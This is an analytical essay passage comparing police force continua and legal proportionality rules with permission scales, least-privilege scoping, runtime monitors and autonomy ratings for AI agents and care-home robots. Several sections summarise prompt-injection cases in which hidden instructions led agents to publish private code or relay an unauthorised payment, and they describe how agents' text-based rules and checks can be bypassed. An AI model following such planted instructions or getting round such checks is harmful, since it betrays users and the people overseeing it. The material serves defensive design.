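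Police agencies ranked resistance much more consistently than force. Of the 371 agencies that described an order of resistance, 81% used one of two nearly identical orders. This is probably because resistance can be ranked by how much it threatens the officer, whereas force can be ranked by pain, lasting injury or risk of death. Pepper spray is very painful but seems to cause few long-term injuries, so its rank depends on which of these a department cares about most. Rankings of where on the body a robot may hit someone have the same problem.

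Some departments have tried to avoid ranking force. Colorado Springs drew its options as a wheel around an officer, with deadly force next to soft holds, so that officers wouldn't see them as a ladder. But its written policy still ranked resistance and matched force to it. Of the 48 agencies that used a full or partial wheel, 21 likewise tied force to resistance in writing. It seems hard to tell officers when they may use force without ranking it in some way.

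### Testing a ranking

In *Police use-of-force policies should be replaced...*, Mourtgos, Adams and Baty (2021) describe a test of one ranking of force against what officers did. They collected every incident of non-lethal force at a large city department in 2018, over 700 in all. The department used one of the most common use-of-force continua in the country, which ranked physical force below pepper spray, batons and Tasers.

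The researchers used optimal scaling, which gives each of these kinds of force the score that best fits the resistance officers faced when they used it. Simply numbering them 1, 2, 3 and 4 would have assumed that the order was right and the steps were equal. If officers had escalated as the policy described, the scores would have risen in the policy's order. But pepper spray scored below physical force, and physical force, batons and Tasers scored almost the same.

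The scores reflect how much people resisted, not how badly the force hurt them. Pepper spray scored low because officers tended to use it on people who resisted less, and they might have done so even if it were the most painful option. So the test doesn't establish the true order of severity, but it is evidence against the idea that the policy's levels described how officers in this department escalated. Mourtgos and colleagues reasonably ask where departments got their rankings. They suspect that tools such as the Taser sometimes start high on the list because they are new.

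The order in which a policy ranks types of force can affect who gets hurt. Mourtgos reports in *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy* that ranking physical force below less-lethal tools was associated with more injuries to officers and fewer injuries to the people they were trying to control. A department that ranks force by severity therefore also has to decide how to weigh officers' injuries against those of the people they are trying to control.

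A force continuum at best ranks levels of force without equal steps between them, which also causes trouble for researchers. Terrill and colleagues describe an earlier measure, the force factor, which subtracts the highest level of resistance in an encounter from the highest level of force. An officer who uses level 4 force against level 2 resistance scores +2. Subtraction only makes sense if the steps are equal, so that going from a grip to a punch is as big a step as going from a punch to a baton. If punches and batons are nearly equal, two officers with the same score may have behaved very differently.

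### How a policy can work with the wrong ranking

A force policy ranks acts, but it also forbids them. If a department allows Tasers only against people who attack, an officer may not use one on someone who merely pulls away. The rule reduces Taser use even if the policy is wrong to rank a Taser as worse than a punch. That mistake may still do harm, since the officer might throw a punch instead.

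In 1830, the year after its founding, London's Metropolitan Police responded to complaints about officers' use of truncheons by banning officers from using them on anyone who was only being verbally abusive. The rule did not require anyone to rank the truncheon on a scale of force. *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics* (Shelfer, 2024) reports that complaints fell after the ban.

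The modern evidence on restraint is mixed. *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (2017) examined 3,340 incidents in three American agencies and found that officers under the most restrictive policy consistently used force less readily. Because the study compared very few policies, the difference could also reflect better training, different supervisors or a calmer city at the strictest agency.

Shelfer compared many more agencies (114) and found no sign that stricter policies were associated with less force or fewer injuries, but the data weren't good enough to detect small effects. The two findings are compatible if strict rules make a modest difference that is hard to see in citywide totals. They are much harder to reconcile with the idea that rewriting a policy alone will greatly reduce force.

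Terrill and colleagues also compared eight cities in detail to find the best kind of policy, but didn't find one. Columbus and Fort Wayne both listed levels of force without explicitly tying them to resistance, yet Columbus officers used the least force relative to the resistance they met and Fort Wayne officers used the second most. Knoxville's officers rated their policy the most useful of the eight, but the city had the highest rate of injuries to officers and the second highest to citizens. In St. Petersburg, citizens suffered the fewest injuries and filed the fewest complaints, but officers rated the policy the least useful. So the people who must follow a permission scale are not reliable judges of how well it protects everyone else.

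Officers' opinions still matter because they can indicate whether officers are able to follow the rules. *Less Lethal Force Policy and Police Officer Perceptions* (2013) surveyed 990 patrol officers in three agencies. Officers whose department used a loose, nonlinear model were significantly less likely to think their policy gave enough guidance on when they could use force. But officers also disliked linear policies that constrained them too tightly. The study suggests a linear design that guides officers without restricting their options too much. Such a design may satisfy officers, but the survey doesn't show whether it would reduce injuries.

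Mourtgos and colleagues would drop force continua and let officers choose any force that meets the legal test of reasonableness. The National Consensus Policy, which the International Association of Chiefs of Police has adopted, also strongly discourages continua. But the reasonableness test is vague, and force can be reasonable without being necessary. *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (Sutton and Dahir, 2025) examined the 100 largest US cities' policies up to 2023 and found that 48% had adopted some version of a stricter rule, under which force must be necessary and proportional to the threat.

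Departments have found it easier to agree on bans. Among 89 large departments, the share that restricted chokeholds rose from 22% in 2015–16 to 92% in 2023. Las Vegas forbids them, while Chicago allows them as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. Neither city had to decide whether a chokehold is worse than a blow with a baton. But bans also leave gaps, because they cover only what somebody has thought to list. Only 41% of the 100 cities restrict using pepper spray on handcuffed people.

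### Courts and the proportionality principle

Police force continua set out how much force suits a given amount of resistance. Courts decide how much evidence the police need for searches and arrests. Slobogin proposed a general rule for this, the proportionality principle, in *The World Without a Fourth Amendment* (1991). The more a search or seizure intrudes on someone, the surer the police should be that it will succeed, for example by finding evidence or catching the right person.

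Police may act only when *p* ≥ *t*(*I*), where *p* is the probability that the act will succeed, *I* is how intrusive it is, and the threshold *t* rises with *I*. In Slobogin's version, the threshold rises continuously, so a slightly more intrusive search requires slightly more certainty. American law officially has two fixed thresholds. Police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly and question them, and "probable cause" to arrest them. Courts have never attached exact numbers to these standards, but probable cause is closer to "more likely than not" than to a hunch.

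The lower step dates from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Before then, the only standard was probable cause, which the Supreme Court came to see as too demanding for a brief stop. Slobogin argues that two steps are still too few. At the bottom, the Court has held that police can follow a pedestrian in a car or question people at work without any suspicion, because neither counts as a seizure. At the top, holding someone in jail before trial requires only probable cause, the same as arresting them. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), the state wanted surgeons to remove a bullet from a suspect, and the Court found that probable cause wasn't enough. With no higher step to use, it added separate requirements, including a "compelling need" for the evidence.

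Judges may already use something closer to a sliding scale, requiring more evidence for more intrusive searches. *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* argues that the Supreme Court demands stronger evidence for searching a home than for searching a car, though it calls both standards probable cause. Because the Court doesn't admit this, some police and lower courts take intrusiveness into account and others don't.

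The article's main example is an arrest based on AI facial recognition. In 2022, the software listed Alonzo Sawyer as a possible match for a man who had assaulted a bus driver. Police arrested him with hardly any other investigation and held him for about a week. They then searched the house where he had been staying and talked to relatives, who confirmed that he had been miles away. Under the article's proposal, "graduated probable cause", the match might have justified looking at his phone records but not jailing him. The police had milder options that would have exposed the mistake, but they used them only after putting him in jail.

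### Does a sliding scale become guesswork?

The law professor Anthony Amsterdam considered a similar sliding scale in 1974 and rejected it. He agreed that it made sense in theory, but thought it would turn the Fourth Amendment into a giant Rorschach blot, in which everyone could see what they liked. Courts would judge each search on its own facts, so the police would get little guidance for the next one. He feared that in practice people would be only as secure as the police chose to make them.

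Slobogin replies that the clear rules Amsterdam wanted don't exist. "Probable cause" and "reasonable suspicion" are vague enough that judges adjust them to suit the intrusion, the crime and other circumstances. Under the proportionality principle, judges would have to do this openly and would have fewer factors to weigh. Rules for familiar situations would develop gradually. Slobogin also wants someone other than the investigator to approve every non-emergency search or seizure, so the police often wouldn't interpret the scale themselves.

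This is a good answer to the claim that tiers are precise, but it doesn't entirely resolve Amsterdam's worry. A sliding scale gives an officer more room than fixed tiers do to decide that a ten-minute stop is only slightly intrusive, and in an emergency nobody else is there to check. Slobogin himself suggests treating any stop of more than about ten minutes as an arrest, which adds a fixed threshold to the sliding scale.

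Slobogin also accepts that a cruder rule can sometimes be better. He quotes the scholar Wayne LaFave, who compares two hypothetical rules. The first is complicated and would always give the right result if applied correctly, but officers manage that only 75% of the time. The second is easy to apply and gives the right result 90% of the time. Slobogin agrees that the second rule is better, as long as its mistakes aren't too serious.

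In *Do We Need a New Fourth Amendment?*, a review of Slobogin's 2007 book on the same principle, Kerr objects to what the scale measures. Slobogin would use opinion surveys to help decide how intrusive a search is, but Kerr argues that people's perceptions don't measure their privacy interests. He also argues that the chance of finding evidence doesn't measure how much the government needs it. Under Slobogin's approach, a search with a 90% chance of finding a stolen bicycle would be easier to justify than an equally intrusive one with a 20% chance of finding a kidnapped child. Slobogin mostly leaves out the seriousness of the crime because he thinks it is hard to judge and easy to manipulate, but he does allow a lower threshold where the police would otherwise have no realistic chance of detecting clearly harmful future conduct.

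Kerr also thinks the method is needlessly complicated, because judges would have to master survey research. This matters less for a company that can survey people before it sells a robot than for a judge deciding one case. The company would still face his first objection, as well as the problem that people's ratings of the same search vary widely.

### When the officer is a robot

Police robots are the most direct test of whether these rules can apply to machines. *Regulating Police Robots*, by Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, describes robots that patrol streets, answer emergency calls, look for offenders and, rarely, use force. It raises the possibility of extending the laws that govern officers to robots.

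That would be difficult even at the bottom of the continuum. An officer's presence counts as no force, and the National Institute of Justice regards it as the best way to resolve a situation. But police robots often carry thermal cameras and microphones, and some can read number plates or recognise faces. A patrolling robot can therefore collect a great deal of data while staying at the continuum's mildest level, and a rule written for human officers would not cover most of what it does to passers-by.

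The top of the continuum has a different problem, which is that officers may shoot someone who seriously threatens their lives, but a robot has no life to protect. A man who swings a bat at an officer may be about to kill someone, but if he swings it at a robot in an empty car park, he is only damaging equipment. A robot that copied the table of force and resistance would treat both as attacks and could hit the man. It should be able to retreat, wait or accept the damage, and use force only if a person is in danger.

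Robots can make police more or less likely to use force. In 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and killed an active shooter after negotiations failed. That year, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a hostage-taker who had barricaded himself in. San Francisco later approved a proposal to let police robots use force, then reversed the decision after a public backlash.

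Isaacs and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to assess police robots in the abstract, because one robot can do many jobs. It might patrol by itself, travel to an address under supervision, and have an arm that a human controls. Grading each task would therefore be more useful than grading the whole robot. The same goes for a care-home robot that both carries trays and steadies residents.

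### People who owe the machine nothing

Most AI agents have no authority over the people around them, so the worst part of a police continuum for them to copy is the rule that more resistance permits more force. The police table allows an officer to use a firm grip on someone who ignores a lawful order, and to cause pain if that person pulls away. If a resident ignores the care-home robot's reminder about her tablet, she is declining it. If she pulls her arm away, she has withdrawn any consent to be touched. Each time she resists, the robot's permissions should shrink rather than grow.

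A resident's refusal to obey does not by itself justify an exception. A robot might hold a confused resident back from a busy road because the traffic endangers her, but it should let go once she is safe.

The proportionality principle transfers better because it depends on what the agent knows, not on whether the person obeys. If the care-home robot hears a thud in a bathroom, a slight suspicion that someone has fallen is enough to justify calling through the door. Opening the door requires a stronger suspicion, and sending live video to a nurse might require an even stronger one.

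Unlike Slobogin's version, though, a rule for the robot has to include how serious a fall could be. Let *B* be the benefit to the resident if she has fallen and the robot opens the door, and *C* the cost to her if she has only dropped a bottle of shampoo. If *p* is the probability of a fall, the expected benefit of opening the door outweighs the expected cost when:

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

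If finding her after a fall matters nine times as much as not walking in on her, the robot should open the door when the chance of a fall is above 10%. If the two matter equally, the threshold is 50%. The threshold rises with the imposition, as Slobogin wants, and falls as the danger grows. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Kerr's doubts about surveys apply to that choice too. The formula also assumes the robot can only open the door or wait, but it could call out first. If she answers that she is fine and wants to be left alone, the chance of a serious fall drops and the imposition of going in rises.

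One advantage an agent has over a police officer is that it can apply a complicated rule without forgetting part of it under pressure. If software applied LaFave's complicated rule correctly 95% of the time, that rule would do better than the simple one. But an agent can follow a rule perfectly and still be mistaken about the facts, as when software wrongly matched Sawyer's face. When a robot reports a 90% chance of a fall, it should be right about nine times in ten. Its makers can check this against records of past alarms before they let it open doors.

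## Does least privilege support a single scale of permissions?

In computer security, the principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the permissions they need to do their job. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. For example, a care-home robot that may open a bathroom door after a suspected fall doesn't need a key to that door for the rest of the day.

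Few organisations achieve least privilege. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, 99.8% of which had more permissions than they needed. Unneeded permissions do no harm while nobody uses them, which is probably why they last. AI agents make them more dangerous because an agent chooses its own steps, and anyone who can slip an instruction into something it reads may be able to influence those steps.

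### Comparing sets of permissions

Least privilege ranks one set of permissions as larger than another only if it contains everything in the other and something more. Suppose a care home has a night robot that may listen at bedroom doors and call a nurse, and a walking frame that may grip its user's forearm and brake its own wheels. Neither machine's set of permissions contains the other's, so least privilege doesn't rank them. The smallest set that contains both has all four permissions, which would give either machine two it doesn't need.

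When the list of permissions is long, most pairs of sets can't be ranked by inclusion, because neither set contains the other. A list of *n* permissions has 2ⁿ possible sets. If set A fits inside set B, each permission is in both, only in B, or in neither, which gives 3ⁿ possibilities. A and B are identical in 2ⁿ of these, so inclusion ranks 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ pairs of different sets. With four permissions, that is 81 − 16 = 65 of 120 pairs. With fifteen, it is fewer than 3% of about 537 million pairs.

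Some permissions fit on a single scale. GitHub's roles for a code repository run from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin, which makes sense because people who edit code nearly always need to read it too. Other permissions are hard to rank. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) labels resources by whether they need secrecy or protection from tampering, and doesn't rank either label above the other. A diary mainly needs secrecy, while a public price list needs only protection from tampering. To calculate risk, the paper gives both labels the same multiplier, 1.35 in one case. Using the same multiplier is a policy choice and doesn't show that a leak and a forgery are equally bad.

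### The case against a cumulative scale

The argument that a cumulative scale conflicts with least privilege has three steps:

1. Some tasks need an act from a high level without the acts below it.
2. A cumulative scale can permit the high act only by permitting everything below it.
3. An agent with such a task therefore gets permissions it doesn't need, which violates least privilege.

The second step is true by definition, so a defender of the scale has to dispute the first. The powered walking frame seems to support the first step, because the frame only has to steady its user. The defender could reply that the frame does need the lower levels. It can't hold someone without being near her, and to steady her it must measure how she shifts her weight, which is data about her health.

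This reply is fair, because some levels do depend on others. But the frame needs only a pressure reading that it could discard within a second, whereas permission for data collection would also cover cameras, microphones and stored recordings. The frame also has no need to nudge anyone. A software agent that unlocks the fire doors when an alarm sounds needs even less from the lower levels, because it performs a physical act without being near anyone or having data on who is in the building.

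How much a cumulative scale would over-grant depends on how many real tasks resemble these. If all 16 combinations of the four kinds of imposition were equally common, agents would be permitted about one kind they didn't need, on average. If most tasks needed every kind below their highest level, the scale would over-grant little.

The argument doesn't count against a simple ranking of acts, which need not be cumulative.

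### Levels with narrow scopes

A defender of a single scale could also keep the levels but narrow what each one covers. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that summarises the open issues in one GitHub repository. It needs only two read-only tools in that repository, but an older kind of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. A newer kind of token can limit it to exactly what it needs by combining a level (read) with a scope (that repository). According to Parkinson and colleagues, such a token would have prevented a reported attack in which an instruction hidden in a public repository steered an agent into publishing its user's private code.

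Narrow scopes clearly help, but they leave the levels determining little about what an agent may do. A care-home manager could give the walking frame level 4, then narrow data collection to pressure readings and nudging to nothing. If she can remove a permission this way, the scale is no longer cumulative, because level 4 no longer implies that the frame may nudge. Otherwise, the frame still gets a permission it doesn't need.

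Scopes also bring back pairs of permissions where neither includes the other, such as permission to read fifty repositories and permission to edit one. An inspector could still use the level as a quick summary of the most severe kind of act an agent may perform, but would have to read the scopes to learn exactly what the agent may do.

### Permissions that are worse together

Security reviews often check permissions one at a time. Parisel argues that this isn't enough for agents, for two reasons. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve someone else's access (gatekeeping), and what an agent can do depends on what it can get other agents to do as well as on its own permissions (composition).

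Parisel illustrates this with an invented company. One agent asks for the release of a resource and writes the evidence for its request, and another agent reads the evidence and decides. To measure how widely an agent's authority spreads, Parisel defines a distance between any two different resources:

*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

Here *D* is the number of steps from the top of the company's hierarchy down to the lowest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 for how sensitive they are. Finance and engineering share a unit one step down, so a highly sensitive resource in finance and another in engineering are 1.75 × ⅛ ≈ 0.22 apart. Neither agent's authority spans more than 0.22, even including what it can reach through the other agent. The company's limit for a single agent is 0.5, so both pass. But the agent making the request can influence the decision through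 the evidence it writes, and only a check on the two agents together reveals this.

The method finds arrangements that deserve a closer look, but a warning doesn't prove that anyone could exploit them. It also assigns a distance of zero between reading a file and deleting it, and its labels leave out physical safety, so it couldn't yet assess a robot's arm.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

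A scale that rates agents by the most severe thing they may do would miss such combinations. Suppose the care-home robot hears a resident say that she dreads being a burden, and later tells her that skipping her tablet makes extra work for the nurses. Listening and reminding each seem fairly mild, but using what she said makes the reminder much harder to resist. A cumulative scale would even grant both permissions together, because permission to nudge would include permission to collect the data that makes nudges effective.

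### Fitting permissions to the task

Surapani and colleagues identify five places where designers can narrow an agent's permissions. For an assistant that has to arrange a meeting with one colleague, they might look like this:

| Where to narrow | Question | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | Which tools can the agent see? | Calendar and email, but not payments |
| Invocation | Does this step need the tool? | No email until it has found a free time |
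| Argument | What may it do with the tool? | Send one invitation, to this colleague only |
| Data | How much of the result does the model receive? | Free and busy times, without the names of appointments |
| Delegation | What may a helper agent do? | Compare times, but send nothing |

The limits set by least privilege don't form a single scale. An assistant that can use one tool freely doesn't clearly rank above or below one that has ten tools with tight limits on each. Permissions can also go out of date during a task. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that is valid as the first step may be invalid as the fiftieth.

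Nobody could set all these limits by hand for every task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a small language model could choose at least the tools. The data were 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company, 500 for training and 100 for testing. The model read each task's description and chose from 15 permissions, such as reading a database or emailing someone outside the company. Noyan gave each permission one to three points for risk, 31 in total, and compared how many points different methods left an agent with:

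| How the agent gets permissions | Average risk points left | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| It gets all 15 | 31 | 0% |
| Its department's limits apply | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Its department's limits and the model's choice both apply | 4.85 | 84.4% |

Fitting permissions to the task removed three times as much risk as fitting them to the department. But the measure makes strict systems look better than they are, because it also counts removing permissions that the task needs. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. With both limits in place, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed.

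Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without permissions they need and have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks need) of at least 0.90. No version of the model met both conditions, and neither did Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model. The tasks were also all legitimate, and an attacker who could tamper with a task's description might cause the model to grant too much.

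The experiment also shows that banning combinations of permissions can take away access that tasks need. One of Noyan's rules stopped agents from having both web access and access to uploaded files, since an agent with both could leak a file. When Noyan switched off the model and applied the rule to everything a department might need, 28 of the 90 data and analytics tasks lost web access they required. None of the 28 needed an uploaded file. A better rule might block web access only after an agent has opened an uploaded file, but Noyan hasn't tested such a rule.

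The permission to read databases accounted for about a third of the model's excess permissions, weighted by risk. Noyan would split that permission by how sensitive the data are. The lowest level of the proposed scale, data collection, is too broad in the same way.

### Charging agents for permissions

Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent's permissions grow and shrink during a task, which they call elastic least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline and can ask for more, within limits its owner has set. The extra permissions draw on a budget that refills over time.

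When the agent plans its next step, it can see the marginal cost of a new permission, which is what that permission would add to its bill given what it already holds. It can also see the holding cost, which is what it pays each minute for permissions it isn't using, and it can release a permission early to stop paying. A separate program issues and withdraws the permissions, so the limits still hold if the agent ignores the prices.

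Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price per minute is:

price = *s* × (sum of the permissions' weights), where *s* = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

In the researchers' example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier *s* rises with φ, the share of a forbidden combination that the agent already has. The main forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of these three and 3 for an agent with two. The issuing program always refuses to grant the third.

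Suppose an agent has read public comments, which are untrusted, and now has to fix a fault in a public repository. Reading the code counts as 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Permission to write would also let the agent change things, so reading and writing together count as (1 + 3) × 3 = 12, or 14 with the 2 more added for a second request.

| Approach | Calculation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Read for 6 minutes, then read and write for 6, then release both | 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 | 93 |
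| Read and write for 20 minutes | 20 × 12 | 240 |

Most of the reduction comes from releasing permissions early. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes would total 240 units. Releasing them after 12 minutes lowers the total by 96, to 144, and waiting to request write access lowers it by another 51, to 93.

The example is an illustrative simulation with numbers the researchers chose, and they don't know whether real agents would respond to prices. Agents do have room to be more careful. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which six of eleven language models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

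In a second example, a hidden instruction makes an agent collect its user's private code. The ban on the forbidden combination stops the agent from publishing the code, even after it loses access to the private repositories, because it may still have what it read. But the agent still reads eight private repositories before its budget runs out. Because a secret can leak in seconds, the budget's limit on how long an agent can hold extra permissions may not prevent a leak.

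Elastic least privilege rates every permission in the same unit, but it doesn't give each one a fixed place on a single scale, because the rating depends on what else the agent has. Reading the code is rated at 1.5 units per minute alone and 3 alongside write access. Parkinson and colleagues also say that administrators set the ratings, which aren't estimates of harm. A care home that used such a scheme to grade imposition would still have to decide how much filming someone counts relative to touching them.

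### What something outside the agent can enforce

All of these schemes need rules that hold whatever the agent decides. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four widely used open-source agents and found that the rules often do not hold. Such agents keep some of their security guidance in text files, which only influence the language model, and later text can override them. In all four, the checks on file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming messages, so an attacker who took over that code might be able to get around the checks.

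How well a rule can hold depends on the kind of imposition:

| Imposition | Limits that something outside the agent can enforce | What those limits miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Withhold a password, disconnect a microphone | What the agent works out from data it may see |
| Presence | Closed zones, maximum speed, minimum distance | Whether the person wants it there |
| Nudging and other influence | Whom it may address, how often and at what length | Whether a message is deceptive or manipulative |
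| Physical action | Maximum force, speed and grip | Whether the person has consented |

Withholding a credential is about as firm as a limit on data access can be, because an agent can't misuse a password it never receives. A sensor with two uses is harder to restrict. For example, the camera a robot uses to avoid hitting a chair also films the resident getting dressed beside it. A separate chip could turn the video into a rough map of obstacles and pass only the map to the agent, but this would require trusting the chip.

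A robot's motor controller can enforce zones and speed limits in much the same way, by keeping the robot out of a bedroom or capping its speed at walking pace. For touch, it can limit the robot's force using contact measurements.

Speech has no equally clear boundary. Software can cap the length of a message, but it can't easily tell whether "your daughter will be upset" is true, or whether the robot is saying it to inform the resident or to frighten her. Another AI system could review each message, but it would have to make the same kind of judgement. A list of approved sentences would be a firm limit that a nurse could check in an afternoon, but it would rule out any real conversation.

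The same difficulty applies to software agents. Surapani and colleagues explain that a check close to the language model has more information about the task but less power to stop an action. A check at the mail server is harder to avoid, but it has less information about the task, so it might pass a properly addressed email that contains customer data from a different task.

Differences in how well each permission can be limited are a further reason not to make the scale cumulative. Physical action is at the top of the scale but has some of the clearest limits, while influence is one level lower and has the weakest. If permission to touch included permission to persuade, every robot that steadied people on the stairs would also be allowed to persuade them, which is the power its operator is least able to check. Leaving the loudspeaker out of a robotic walking frame is a much more reliable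 way to stop it from pressuring anyone than trying to limit what it says.

### Checking a robot while it moves

A movement that was safe when a robot got permission to start may be unsafe a second later, for instance because someone has stepped in front of the robot. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents software that sits between an agent and a robot's motors. The software can allow a request, change it (for example by lowering the speed), refuse it or refer it to a person. It then monitors the movement and can interrupt it.

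Qin and colleagues tested the software only in simulation, with a robot arm on a mobile base. The software stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they began and detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during a movement. Their versions of two earlier systems also stopped 96.2%, but detected no violations during a movement because they checked only before it started.

The detection rate varied with what went wrong:

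| Violation during a movement | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Too fast | 73.5% |
| Too much force | 68.8% |
| In a forbidden zone | 50.3% |
| Too close to a person | 24.8% |

These rates mostly reflect settings the researchers chose. They gave the software a preset chance of noticing a violation, which ranged from 30% to 90% across the simulated environments and averaged 60%. The software checked for people coming too close only in the environment meant for sharing with people, which came up in about a quarter of trials. The 24.8% is therefore a poor estimate of how well a real robot would notice someone, but it shows how much depends on choosing the right setting. A care home would need to keep that monitoring on all the time.

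Setting the chance of noticing to 100% raised detection to 96.4%. The researchers didn't measure how many false alarms this would cause, and a robot that kept stopping unnecessarily could leave a resident halfway out of her chair. Attempts to return the robot to an earlier safe state succeeded only 53.3% of the time, partly because some actions could not be undone. None of the six kinds of violation in the simulation involved anything the robot might say.

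Even a perfect rule fails if the robot is wrong about its surroundings. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of research on this problem by the founder and head of the company STATE16, uses "silent failure" to describe when a robot acts on a false or unreliable picture of the world while all its software appears to be working. A model's confidence in an action is therefore not enough to authorise it.

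In Or's example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a safety margin of 0.2 metres, it needs this much clear space:

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

If something blocks the robot's view and it can reliably see only 0.8 metres, it shouldn't continue at that speed, however confident the model is. By the same formula, it could continue at 1 metre per second, which requires only 0.76 metres. The permitted speed depends on how far the robot can reliably see at that moment, so a licence level can't set it in advance.

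Or describes a cautious rule that permits an action only if it would be safe in every situation consistent with the robot's uncertainty. A robot that followed it in a crowded dining room might hardly move. The rule also requires the robot to know how uncertain it is. If an outdated map shows two metres of empty floor where a resident is now standing, the robot will calculate that moving is safe and drive into her. Withholding a password, by contrast, works even if the agent is completely mistaken about the world.

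## How much should an agent decide alone, and does human approval help?

A permission sets what an agent may do, but someone or something still has to decide when to do it. How much an act imposes on people doesn't depend on who decided on it, though several scales for AI agents don't separate the two. Many developers rely on approval gates for safety, where an agent must wait for a person to allow an action. Recent experiments suggest that these gates often work badly.

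### Who decides, and on what

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting without consulting anyone. The scale became very influential, and Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken it.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each with its own level. A care-home robot could listen for falls all night and judge whether a thud was serious, but leave a nurse to decide what to do and then do it. Another robot might fetch a walking frame alone, but only when a nurse sent it. The first has more autonomy in gathering and analysing information, and the second has more in carrying out an action, so neither is simply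 more autonomous.

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the user's role instead. The same hold on a resident's arm could happen at any of their five levels:

| Level | User's role | How the robot might come to hold the resident's arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The nurse steers the robot's hand with a controller |
| 2 | Collaborator | The nurse and the robot share the job of helping her up, and can swap parts |
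| 3 | Consultant | The robot plans the movement and asks the nurse which side is weaker |
| 4 | Approver | The robot plans everything and asks the nurse to approve the hold |
| 5 | Observer | The robot decides alone, and the nurse can only watch or press the emergency stop |

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate. Such a certificate would be useful, but it wouldn't show how much the agent imposes on people. A program that does sums in the background all day could need a level 5 certificate, while a surgical robot that follows a surgeon's hands might need only level 1.

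AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses a four-step scale that combines an agent's autonomy with what it can do. The scale runs from "no agency", where a person starts a read-only task, to "full agency", where the agent starts work on its own. In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, Huang (2025) objects that a read-only agent still chooses what to look up and how to combine it, which can expose private information. He also points out that the scale has no clear place for an agent that reads widely without supervision, or for one that can change things but needs approval every time. He proposes a grid with three kinds of access (read, write, or both) and three levels of independence.

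Huang then turns the grid back into a single number by giving each dimension one to three points and multiplying them. He considers an agent that watches for fraud around the clock but can't block a payment less risky than one that can change data but needs approval each time. Yet his formula gives the fraud agent 1 × 3 = 3 points and the other agent 2 × 1 = 2. Any such formula depends on an assumption about how much supervision makes up for how much power, and Huang's assumption contradicts his own judgement of these two agents.

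### A score of zero for watching

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates an agent's autonomy separately from its efficacy, which is how much it can affect its surroundings. Autonomy is rated from A.0 to A.5 and efficacy from E.0 to E.5. The Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools, both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets E.1 for efficacy because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude gets E.3.

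The efficacy score combines how much control an agent has with where it has it:

| Environment | Can only observe | Constrained control | Intermediate control | Comprehensive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, the agent affects the real world only through people, as when a chatbot gives someone advice. In a physical environment, it can act on objects directly.

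In the three columns for agents with some control, each step down or to the right adds one point. If the observation column followed the same pattern, an agent that only observed would score 0 in a simulation, 1 in a mediated environment and 2 in a physical one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it 0 in all three because it has no direct causal influence on its surroundings. That is reasonable for a measure of causal power, and they don't count something as an agent unless it can influence its environment.

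E.0 would be badly wrong as a measure of imposition, because a camera that films a resident washing gets that score while a welding arm behind a fence gets at least E.3. The score can also change when the imposition doesn't. If the camera alerts a nurse to falls, it affects the world through the nurse and could arguably count as E.2. It films the resident either way, and the higher-scoring version also benefits her.

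Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their scores heuristics for judging a system in advance. They say the weights for the three environments may need adjusting, and the matrix could account for speed, scale and whether an action is reversible. Reversibility would matter for recordings, which are hard to take back, but only if the matrix stopped treating observation as having no impact.

### Scoring nearly a million actions

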